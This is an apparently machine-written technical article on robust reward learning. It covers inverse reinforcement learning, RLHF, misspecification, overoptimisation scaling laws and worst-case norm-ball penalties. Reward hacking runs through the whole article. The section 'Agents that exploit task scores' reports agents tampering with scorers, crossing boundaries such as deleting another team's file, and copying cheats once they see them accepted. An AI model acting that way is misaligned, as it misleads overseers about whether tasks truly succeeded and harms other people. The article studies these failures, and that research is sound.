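# Robust reward learning under misspecification: optimising against worst-case rewards within a budget

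## Rewards, policies and how rewards are learned

Robust reward learning is a family of machine learning methods for training an agent when its designers have reason to doubt the reward it trains on. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them, so wrong rewards can lead to bad behaviour. People rarely manage to write down rewards that express everything they care about, so researchers often have a program infer them from human behaviour or judgements, but the inferred rewards are also wrong in places. A robust method therefore starts from a limited set of reward functions, any of which could be the right one, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable of them.

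The *true reward* expresses what the people concerned want, and the agent never sees it. The agent trains on a *proxy reward*, which is either learned by a program or written by hand. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The designers want short commutes, so the true reward is minus the total commute time. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes as long as everyone drives normally, but automated cars can also raise it by blocking the on-ramps.

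### Policies and expected reward

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to each pair of state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, possibly at random. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$. The expected reward of a policy, or its discounted return, is

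$$J(\pi,R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to one, so $J$ is on the same scale as a single reward. Some authors leave it out, which only rescales $J$ by a constant.

The *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted in the same way:

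$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Each visit to a pair earns that pair's reward, so one can add up the rewards pair by pair instead of step by step:

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and an agent spends its first step in one state, where it earns 2, and every later step in another, where it earns 1 per step. The occupancies of the two states are 0.1 and 0.9, so the expected reward is $0.1\times 2+0.9\times 1=1.1$.

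Expected reward is therefore linear in the reward function, and most of the theory of robust reward learning leans on this. In particular, if $\tilde R$ is the proxy and $R$ the true reward, the amount by which the proxy flatters a policy is

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\big(\tilde R(s,a)-R(s,a)\big).$$

An error in the proxy reward at a state-action pair matters more the more time the policy spends there, from having no effect if the policy never visits the pair to counting in full if it spends all its time there.

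Much of what follows uses a small example. An agent chooses once among three actions, A, B and C, with proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and then the episode ends. With one state and one step, the occupancy measure is the probability of each action. A *reference policy* is a known policy from which researchers measure distance or error. In practice it might be human behaviour, or a language model before reinforcement learning. Here it picks each action a third of the time and earns an expected proxy reward of 0.67. The greedy policy always takes A and earns 1.0.

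### Two routes to a learned reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations. Ng and Russell set out the problem and the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their reason for learning a reward instead of copying the demonstrator is that a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats this argument. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* adds that imitation keeps an agent close to what people already know how to do, while an agent that optimises a reward can find strategies nobody has demonstrated.

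To work backwards from actions to rewards, the algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions depend on the reward. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator acts optimally. Boltzmann rationality instead allows for mistakes, but makes them rarer the more reward they lose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives the probability of action $a$ in a single decision as proportional to $\exp(\beta R(a))$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If the three actions really are worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 to a demonstrator with $\beta=1$, that person takes them about 44%, 36% and 20% of the time. With $\beta=10$, the shares are about 88%, 12% and almost 0%. An algorithm that knows $\beta$ can calculate the differences between the rewards from these frequencies.

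*Preference learning* asks for less. People see two options and pick the better one, and the algorithm fits scores that make their picks likely. The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{A preferred to C})=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(C)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(C))}}.$$

A scores 1.0 and C scores 0.2, so the gap is 0.8 and the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.8})\approx 0.69$ that people choose A. Conversely, if people choose A over C in 69 of 100 comparisons, an algorithm infers a gap of $\ln(0.69/0.31)\approx 0.8$. The gap between A and B is only 0.2, so people prefer A just 55% of the time.

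*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) applies preference learning to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the steps. Developers take a model pretrained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it on good responses written by people. They then collect comparisons between pairs of responses to the same prompt. They use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores each response, usually using the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to increase the score of its responses minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, which serves as the reference policy. The prompt is the state and the response is the action. Many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem, so A, B and C could be three possible responses to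 one prompt.

One variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, though this does not work for tone or tact.

The penalty in RLHF is normally a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outcomes drawn from a distribution $P$, of the logarithm of how much more likely each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$:

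$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The chi-squared divergence instead squares the difference between the two probabilities and divides by the probability under $Q$, so it grows very large when $P$ favours something that $Q$ makes rare:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x\frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}=\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}-1.$$

For the greedy policy against the uniform reference, KL is $\log 3\approx 1.1$ and chi-squared is 2. If the reference took A only 1% of the time, KL would rise to 4.6 and chi-squared to 99. Both are infinite when a policy takes an action that the reference never takes. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) proves that $\chi^2\ge e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$, so a cap on chi-squared also caps KL.

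### Estimation error, partial identifiability and misspecification

A learned reward can differ from the true one for reasons that call for quite different remedies, and people often run them together.

*Estimation error* comes from having too little data. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the annotators correctly, the error in the fitted scores shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons of A against B, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.2, as large as the gap itself. With 10,000, it is about 0.02.

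*Partial identifiability* means that several reward functions explain the data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this can persist even with infinite data. The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. For example, comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 fit exactly as well as 11.0, 10.8 and 10.2, but adding ten to every score changes no decision. Demonstrations can leave more ambiguity. If an expert always takes A and the algorithm assumes that experts act optimally, B may be worth 0.8 and C 0.2, or the reverse. This does not matter while the agent can take A, but without A it has no basis for choosing between B and C. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,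 that under the standard behavioural models the ambiguity does no damage while the agent stays in the environment where the algorithm learned the reward, but that there is no such guarantee in a new environment.

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the proxy reward, or the assumptions used to learn it, and the truth. Suppose A is a fluent answer with an error that annotators miss. Its true reward is 0.5, but they choose as though it were 1.0. The Bradley-Terry formula then fits their choices perfectly, so the mismatch can't be detected from the data, and more comparisons bring the estimate closer to 1.0.

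No method avoids this entirely, because nobody observes a reward directly and every algorithm has to assume some relation between the reward and the data. The usual assumptions are crude. Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that people discount the future exponentially, although psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. The basic Bradley-Terry model uses the same scores for all annotators, although they differ in their values and in how carefully they work. Skalse and Abate find that reward inference with the standard behavioural models is robust to some inaccuracies, but that even a small error about the discount factor, or about how the environment responds to actions, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

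### The worst case within a budget

Robust reward learning replaces the single proxy with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{R}$, the set of reward functions from which the imagined adversary may choose. The general problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;J(\pi,R).$$

The inner minimum is the *worst-case value* of a policy, the lowest expected reward it gets under any reward function in the set. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) lists several sources for the set, including bounds that an expert supplies, a user's answers to questions, and constraints that follow from observed behaviour. Because expected reward is linear in $R$, finding the worst reward for a fixed policy is often easy. When linear inequalities describe the set, for instance, it is a linear program.

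The *budget* determines how large the set of possible rewards is. It might be a cap on how far any reward can lie from the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead uses an assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward, where a lower correlation gives the adversary more freedom. The policy is guaranteed to earn at least its worst-case value only if the true reward lies in the set. Statistics can suggest a budget for estimation error, because the likely size of that error follows from the amount of data, but it generally can't do so for misspecification, so someone has to choose that budget by judgement.

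In the three-action example, suppose that only A's true reward is uncertain and could be 1.0, 0.5 or 0, while the true rewards of B and C match the proxy. The expected true rewards are then as follows.

| Policy | A worth 1.0 | A worth 0.5 | A worth 0 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (greedy) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Uniform reference | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

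The max-min choice between A and B depends on the adversary's budget $\varepsilon$, the most by which it can lower A's reward. The greedy policy, which chooses A, has a worst-case value of $1-\varepsilon$, while B's is 0.8. The robust policy therefore chooses A when the budget is below 0.2 and B when it is above 0.2. If the proxy was right about A, switching to B loses 0.2 in reward.

*Regret* measures that kind of loss. It is the gap between a policy's expected reward and that of the best policy under the same reward function:

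$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',R)-J(\pi,R).$$

Always taking A has a regret of 0, 0.3 and 0.8 in the table's three cases, and always taking B has a regret of 0.2, 0 and 0. The *worst-case regret* is the largest regret over the uncertainty set, which is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Regan and Boutilier prefer to minimise worst-case regret, arguing that maximising worst-case value makes policies too conservative. A reward function under which every policy does badly can lower the worst-case value, but a policy has regret under that function only if another policy would have done better.

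Regret also captures failures that the term *reward hacking* leaves out. Reward hacking broadly means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues make this precise by comparing the optimised policy with the reference policy. If A is worth 0, moving from the reference to the greedy policy raises proxy reward from 0.67 to 1.0 and cuts true reward from 0.33 to 0, which is reward hacking. If A is worth 0.5, both policies earn a true reward of exactly 0.5, so by their definition no hacking has occurred, even though the agent has passed over an action worth 0.8.

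## Why optimising a learned reward can go wrong

Some errors in a learned reward come from wrong assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves, and others from data that rarely cover certain actions. Training a policy to maximise this reward makes the errors matter more than their average size suggests, because the policy tends to choose actions whose reward is overestimated.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

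The behavioural models used in inverse reinforcement learning describe people only crudely. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses how wrong such a model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the demonstrator's actual behaviour, each a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Given unlimited data, the algorithm observes the policy $g(R)$ and returns some proxy $\tilde R$ that explains it, meaning that $f(\tilde R)=g(R)$. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if every such proxy is equivalent to the true reward:

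$$f(\tilde R)=g(R)\ \Longrightarrow\ \tilde R\equiv R\quad\text{for all }R,\tilde R.$$

The definition also requires that $f$ and $g$ differ, that the learned reward is equivalent to the true one when $f$ is correct, and that $g$ never produces a policy that $f$ rules out. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

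The learned reward depends on the assumed model of the demonstrator's behaviour. Besides optimality and Boltzmann rationality, researchers often use maximum causal entropy, which describes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

| Assumed demonstrator | Tolerated if the optimal policies must be right | Tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Nothing | Nothing; even a correct model does not recover the ranking |
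| Boltzmann-rational | Any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some departures, which have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

In the three-action example, an algorithm that assumes $\beta=10$ when the demonstrator's $\beta$ is really 1 infers gaps a tenth of their true size. This is harmless because the ranking stays the same. But if the demonstrator favours C out of habit, and takes A 50%, B 20% and C 30% of the time, the algorithm still identifies A as best but ranks C above B. An agent that cannot take A will then choose C, although B is better. The optimality model is more brittle because it treats every action the demonstrator takes as optimal, so one slip from A to B makes the two look equally good.

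None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about how the environment responds to actions. In the 2023 paper, this result concerns exact equivalence, and Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct ranking. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace equivalence with a distance and show that this is not guaranteed.

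To compute the STARC distance between two reward functions, one removes the differences that never affect how they rank policies, rescales what remains of each to length one, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the results. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank policies identically, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and close to 0.5 for almost all pairs. A behavioural model is $\epsilon$-robust if the inferred reward always lies within $\epsilon$ of the true one. If actions have some effect on what happens next, even a tiny error in the discount factor prevents the three standard models from being $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. The same holds for errors about how the environment responds. In the worst case, the inferred reward is therefore at least as far from the true one as a typical reward function picked at random.

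An algorithm can move reward between time steps without changing how well the learned reward explains the data. Suppose a demonstrator can travel to a goal directly, for a reward of 1, or make a two-step detour, for a reward of 0 on each step. The demonstrator discounts at 0.89, but the algorithm assumes 0.90. A second reward function gives 180 for the first step of the detour and $-200$ for the second. At a discount factor of 0.90 the detour is still worth $180-0.90\times200=0$, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two functions. At 0.89 it is worth $180-0.89\times200=2$, so an agent trained on the second function with the demonstrator's discount factor takes the detour, although the direct route is better.

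This counterexample needs large rewards. The penalty on the second step must exceed $1/(0.90-0.89)=100$ to reverse the choice, and the required penalty grows as the two discount factors get closer. A designer who knew that no reward exceeds 10 in magnitude could rule out the counterexample. Skalse and Abate mention such restrictions as a possible way around their theorems, but the restricted set has to contain the true reward.

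Their example of a wrong environment model uses a grid. In the algorithm's model, the agent moves where it aims, but the real floor is slippery, so an agent that aims right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these outcomes, and another might give $-1$ for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1 on the slippery floor, so the demonstrator's behaviour can't distinguish them. But in the algorithm's model, where the agent doesn't slip, the first rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

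The 2024 paper also proves that small errors in the observed policy can mislead the algorithm. For example, in a single decision between three actions, one reward function might assign rewards of 10.001, 10 and 10, and another 9.999, 10 and 10. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta=1$ takes the first action 33.36% of the time under the first function and 33.31% under the second, even though that action is the best under one and the worst under the other. STARC gives this pair the maximum distance, but it ignores the overall scale of the rewards, and a wrong choice here loses only 0.001 in reward.

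These are all worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to prove each one. An algorithm that favours simple rewards may seldom return the bad reward in the pair. But the results do rule out a general guarantee that a roughly correct model of people yields a roughly correct reward, and any guarantee has to come from knowledge about which rewards are plausible.

### Low training error and high regret

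A learned reward can also mislead an agent when the behavioural model is right and the algorithm has fitted the data well. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) uses the term error-regret mismatch for cases where the reward model has a low average error on its training data, but the policy optimal for it has high regret.

They ask which training data exclude the problem. Let $D$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. They call $D$ safe, for an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model satisfying

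$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\tilde R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\max R-\min R}\right]\le\varepsilon$$

leads to an optimal policy with normalised regret below $L$. Normalised regret is regret divided by the gap between the best and worst policies' expected rewards, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the true rewards of actions A, B and C are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, a range of 0.8. The data contain A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. The developers accept any reward model whose average error is at most 2% of the range. A model that is exactly right about A and B but scores C at 1.1 has an average error of $0.01\times0.9/0.8\approx1.1\%$, so it passes. The policy that maximises this model's reward always takes C and has a regret of 0.8, or a normalised regret of 1, the worst possible.

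During training, an error counts in proportion to $D$, but once the policy acts, the same error counts in proportion to the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$. For the policy that always takes C, the ratio $\mu_\pi/D$ at C is 100, so the error at C, which added little to the training error, now counts 100 times as much. Overrating A by 0.9 would have raised the average training error sixty times as much as the error at C did, and the developers would have rejected the model. Large errors can remain after training only where data are scarce, and if some of them are overestimates, maximising the proxy steers the policy towards them.

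There is a positive result. Any distribution that covers every state-action pair is safe if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and a sufficient condition is

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\max_\pi J(\pi,R)-\min_\pi J(\pi,R)}{\max R-\min R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

In the three-action example, the middle fraction is 1 and the rarest action has probability 0.01. To keep normalised regret below one half, the condition requires an average error below about 0.35% of the range. With a million possible actions, the rarest has probability at most one in a million, and the permitted error falls below 0.00004%. Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$, so a better proof could not loosen the condition much.

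If the developers fix $\varepsilon$ in advance, many distributions are unsafe, including any that gives a total probability below $\varepsilon$ to the pairs visited by some policy with a normalised regret of at least $L$. Sometimes no distribution is safe. For example, if the tolerance is 2% and there are 50 bad policies, no two of which visit the same pair, at least one of them gets no more than 2% of the data, however the developers spread it. For a chatbot, the bad policies could give the same harmful answer in different styles, such as putting a cat emoji in place of every space, which hardly ever occurs in training data.

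The KL penalty in RLHF gives only partial protection against errors in the reward model. In a one-step problem with penalty weight $\lambda$, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\tilde R(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose the reference policy matches the data above, at 60%, 39% and 1%, and $\lambda=0.1$. If the reward model scores C at 1.1, the trained policy takes C only about 4% of the time, so the penalty prevents most of the harm. If the model scores C at 1.7, its average error is 1.9%, which is still within tolerance, but the policy takes C about 94% of the time. Tripling $\lambda$ reduces this to 11%, but it would also limit the policy's improvement if the reward model were correct.

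Fluri and colleagues prove negative results of this kind for regularised training in general and for RLHF in particular. The RLHF theorem assumes that the data come from the reference policy and that every prompt has a response with low true reward that this policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Some reward model then predicts people's choices within the tolerance but still leads to high regret despite the penalty. The condition about unlikely responses is plausible for language models, which give almost every possible response a tiny probability. Measuring error by predicted choices also limits how much an extreme score can add to the measured error, because a predicted probability can't be wrong by more than 1, however wrong the score is.

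These theorems show that a harmful reward model can pass the test, but not how often training finds one. Neural networks often generalise much better than worst-case theory suggests, and Fluri and colleagues treat the learning procedure as a black box. Regularised training is still guaranteed to have lower regret than the reference policy if coverage is full, the error is small enough, and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward. That guarantee is missing for a fixed penalty and a realistic level of error. Fluri and colleagues describe their results as weak evidence that basic alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

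### Selecting for overestimates

Thin data are not necessary for the proxy to flatter the policy. Choosing the highest score among uncertain scores is enough.

Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0.8, and the proxy misjudges each by 0.2, upwards or downwards with equal probability and independently. Each score is correct on average. The agent picks the higher one, which is 1.0 unless both errors are downwards, and that happens a quarter of the time. The average score of the chosen action is therefore

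$$0.75\times1.0+0.25\times0.6=0.9,$$

which is 0.1 too high. With ten such actions the average score is almost exactly 1.0, so the agent nearly always picks an action that the proxy overrates by the full 0.2. More options give the errors more chances to be large and positive.

When the actions really differ, selection also wastes effort. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a proxy score that is the sum of a true reward $X$ and an independent error $Z$. If both have normal distributions with mean zero, an action with proxy score $\hat x$ has an expected true reward of

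$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=\hat x]=\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the true reward and the proxy's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the true reward makes up, on average, only half of a high proxy score. Out of 100 actions, the one with the highest proxy score scores about 3.5 on average, but its average true reward is about 1.8. Choosing with a perfect proxy would give an average true reward of about 2.5. A designer could halve every score to correct the overestimate, but the same action would still rank highest.

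In this model, stronger selection still raises true reward, but more slowly than it raises the proxy. True reward can fall only under other conditions, such as when errors have heavy tails or become systematically worse in the region that optimisation moves towards.

### Measured curves of overoptimisation

Experiments do find such a fall. Gao and colleagues measured it in language models of the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that stood in for the true reward. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the gold model's higher-scoring response was labelled as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

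They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Most of their reinforcement learning runs used no KL penalty. They measured the distance from the initial policy as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-$n$, they used the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence, which gives about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$.

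The gold score first rose and then fell, and these formulas fitted it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ of Boltzmann rationality. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

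Larger proxy reward models gave a lower $\beta$ and so a later, higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. The size of the language model had little effect on where the peak lay, though the experiment compared only two sizes. A KL penalty stopped training earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend heavily on training settings.

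They attribute most of the decline to reward models failing on responses unlike their training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Fluri and colleagues analyse the same movement towards regions with little data, though here ordinary training produced the bad reward models.

The experiment leaves out an important kind of misspecification, which is error in the labels themselves. Human annotators can mislabel answers, for example when they miss an error in a fluent one. In the experiment, the gold model supplied the labels and also served as the truth, so the labels were correct by construction.

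Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found similar curves for direct preference optimisation and related methods. In place of a gold score, they used GPT-4's judgements of which response was better. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off but did not remove the overoptimisation.

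The 2022 study found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They consider a pool of responses whose true rewards have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy that has seen $M$ comparisons and may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from a reference policy. If a fraction $p$ of the pool is relevant to any given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

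$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term gives the early growth with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ that Gao and colleagues observed. The second is a limit set by the data. A policy can't reliably pick good responses that resemble nothing in the comparisons, so once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the reference policy brings no further improvement. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the permitted KL divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

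They tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they took the highest gold score reached by best-of-$n$ sampling, with $n$ up to 8,192, and they repeated the analysis with an idealised form of KL-regularised training. The peaks grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and this explained 95% to 99% of their variation. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxies, growth with $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

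The theory explains a plateau in true reward better than a decline. Its proofs use a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, and maximising such a proxy more strongly never lowers the true reward on average. A decline therefore suggests that the proxy is worse than the data allow or that the assumptions are wrong. The experiments idealise training by reweighting 8,192 responses sampled from the reference policy instead of running reinforcement learning, so they can't reach the very rare responses behind the negative results of Fluri and colleagues. None of the preferences came from people.

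### Agents that exploit task scores

Current agents also exploit imperfect scores in practice. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was using.

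Learned rewards do not explain all of the behaviour that these rates measure. Developers also train agents against automatic checkers, which are hand-written proxies, and an agent's immediate circumstances matter too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. Errors in a learned reward cannot by themselves explain this difference, because it depended on what the agents had seen.

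## How a limit on reward error becomes a penalty on the policy

A designer who can't tell which actions a proxy reward overrates may still be willing to assume that its errors are limited in size. For the most common uncertainty sets, a policy's worst-case value then equals its expected proxy reward minus a penalty that depends only on how the policy behaves, so the designer can train against the worst case without an adversary. Conversely, training with such a penalty protects against a particular set of wrong rewards, as the KL penalty in RLHF does.

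### Rewards within a fixed distance of the proxy

The simplest uncertainty set contains every reward function within some distance $\alpha$ of the proxy $\tilde R$. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, measure the distance with an $L_p$ norm:

$$\mathcal{R}_p=\{R:\ \|\tilde R-R\|_p\le\alpha\},\qquad \|x\|_p=\Big(\sum_{s,a}|x(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

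With $p=1$, the budget $\alpha$ caps the sum of the absolute errors. With $p=2$ it caps the Euclidean distance, and with $p=\infty$ it caps the largest absolute error. The rewards within the budget form a set called a norm ball.

Let $\Delta(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-R(s,a)$ be the cut that the adversary makes at a state-action pair. It is positive where the proxy overrates the pair. A policy loses $\sum\mu_\pi\Delta$ in expected reward, and the adversary wants this sum to be as large as possible. Hölder's inequality limits it:

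$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)\ \le\ \|\mu_\pi\|_q\,\|\Delta\|_p\ \le\ \alpha\,\|\mu_\pi\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The norm with exponent $q$ is the dual of the norm with exponent $p$. The adversary can always reach the limit. For $p$ between 1 and infinity, the cut that does so is

$$\Delta(s,a)=\alpha\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\|\mu_\pi\|_q}\right)^{q-1},$$

so the worst-case value of the policy is exactly

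$$\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}_p}J(\pi,R)=J(\pi,\tilde R)-\alpha\,\|\mu_\pi\|_q.$$

If the adversary cuts the reward of a state-action pair by 0.1, the policy's expected return falls by 0.1 times its occupancy of that pair. The adversary therefore uses most of its budget on the pairs the policy visits most. A policy that spreads its visits over many pairs has a smaller $\|\mu_\pi\|_q$ and loses less return than one that concentrates them on a few.

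The best policy depends strongly on the choice of norm. The table gives the results for the three-action example, in which A, B and C have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 and the budget is 0.5.

| Norm | The adversary's cut | Penalty | Best policy | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | Everything from the most frequent pair | $\alpha\max\mu_\pi$ | A 50%, B 50% | 0.65 |
| $L_2$ | In proportion to occupancy | $\alpha\sqrt{\sum\mu_\pi^2}$ | A 65%, B 35% | 0.56 |
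| $L_\infty$ | The full $\alpha$ from every pair | $\alpha$ | Always A | 0.50 |

Under the $L_1$ budget, a policy that always takes A is guaranteed only $1.0-0.5=0.5$, because the adversary can cut A's reward by the full 0.5. An even split of A and B earns 0.9 under the proxy. It takes each action half the time, so it loses 0.25 however the adversary divides the 0.5 between them, and it keeps 0.65. No policy can guarantee more, because the adversary can use the budget to cut A by 0.35 and B by 0.15. The rewards are then 0.65, 0.65 and 0.2, so no policy can earn more than 0.65.

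The even split is the best policy for any $L_1$ budget between 0.2 and 1.4. Below 0.2, always taking A is best, because the adversary can't close the gap between A and B. Above 1.4, the best policy takes A, B and C a third of the time each, which reduces how much the adversary can lower the expected reward. Minimising worst-case regret under the same budget of 0.5 would put more weight on A.

The $L_\infty$ budget gives the adversary far more freedom, since it can cut every reward by 0.5 at once. But occupancies add up to one, so every policy loses exactly 0.5, and the policy that was best under the proxy is still best. A designer who knows only a bound on the error in each reward therefore gets a guarantee from ordinary training and can't improve it by training robustly.

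A norm ball also weights errors on all pairs equally. When only A's reward was in doubt, the robust policy switched entirely to B. Here it mixes A and B because the adversary can lower B's reward too. Gadot and colleagues extend their results to weighted norms, which let a designer specify that some rewards are more reliable than others. If an error at B counts four times as much toward the $L_1$ budget as an error elsewhere, the best policy takes A 20% of the time and B 80%, and the guarantee rises to 0.74.

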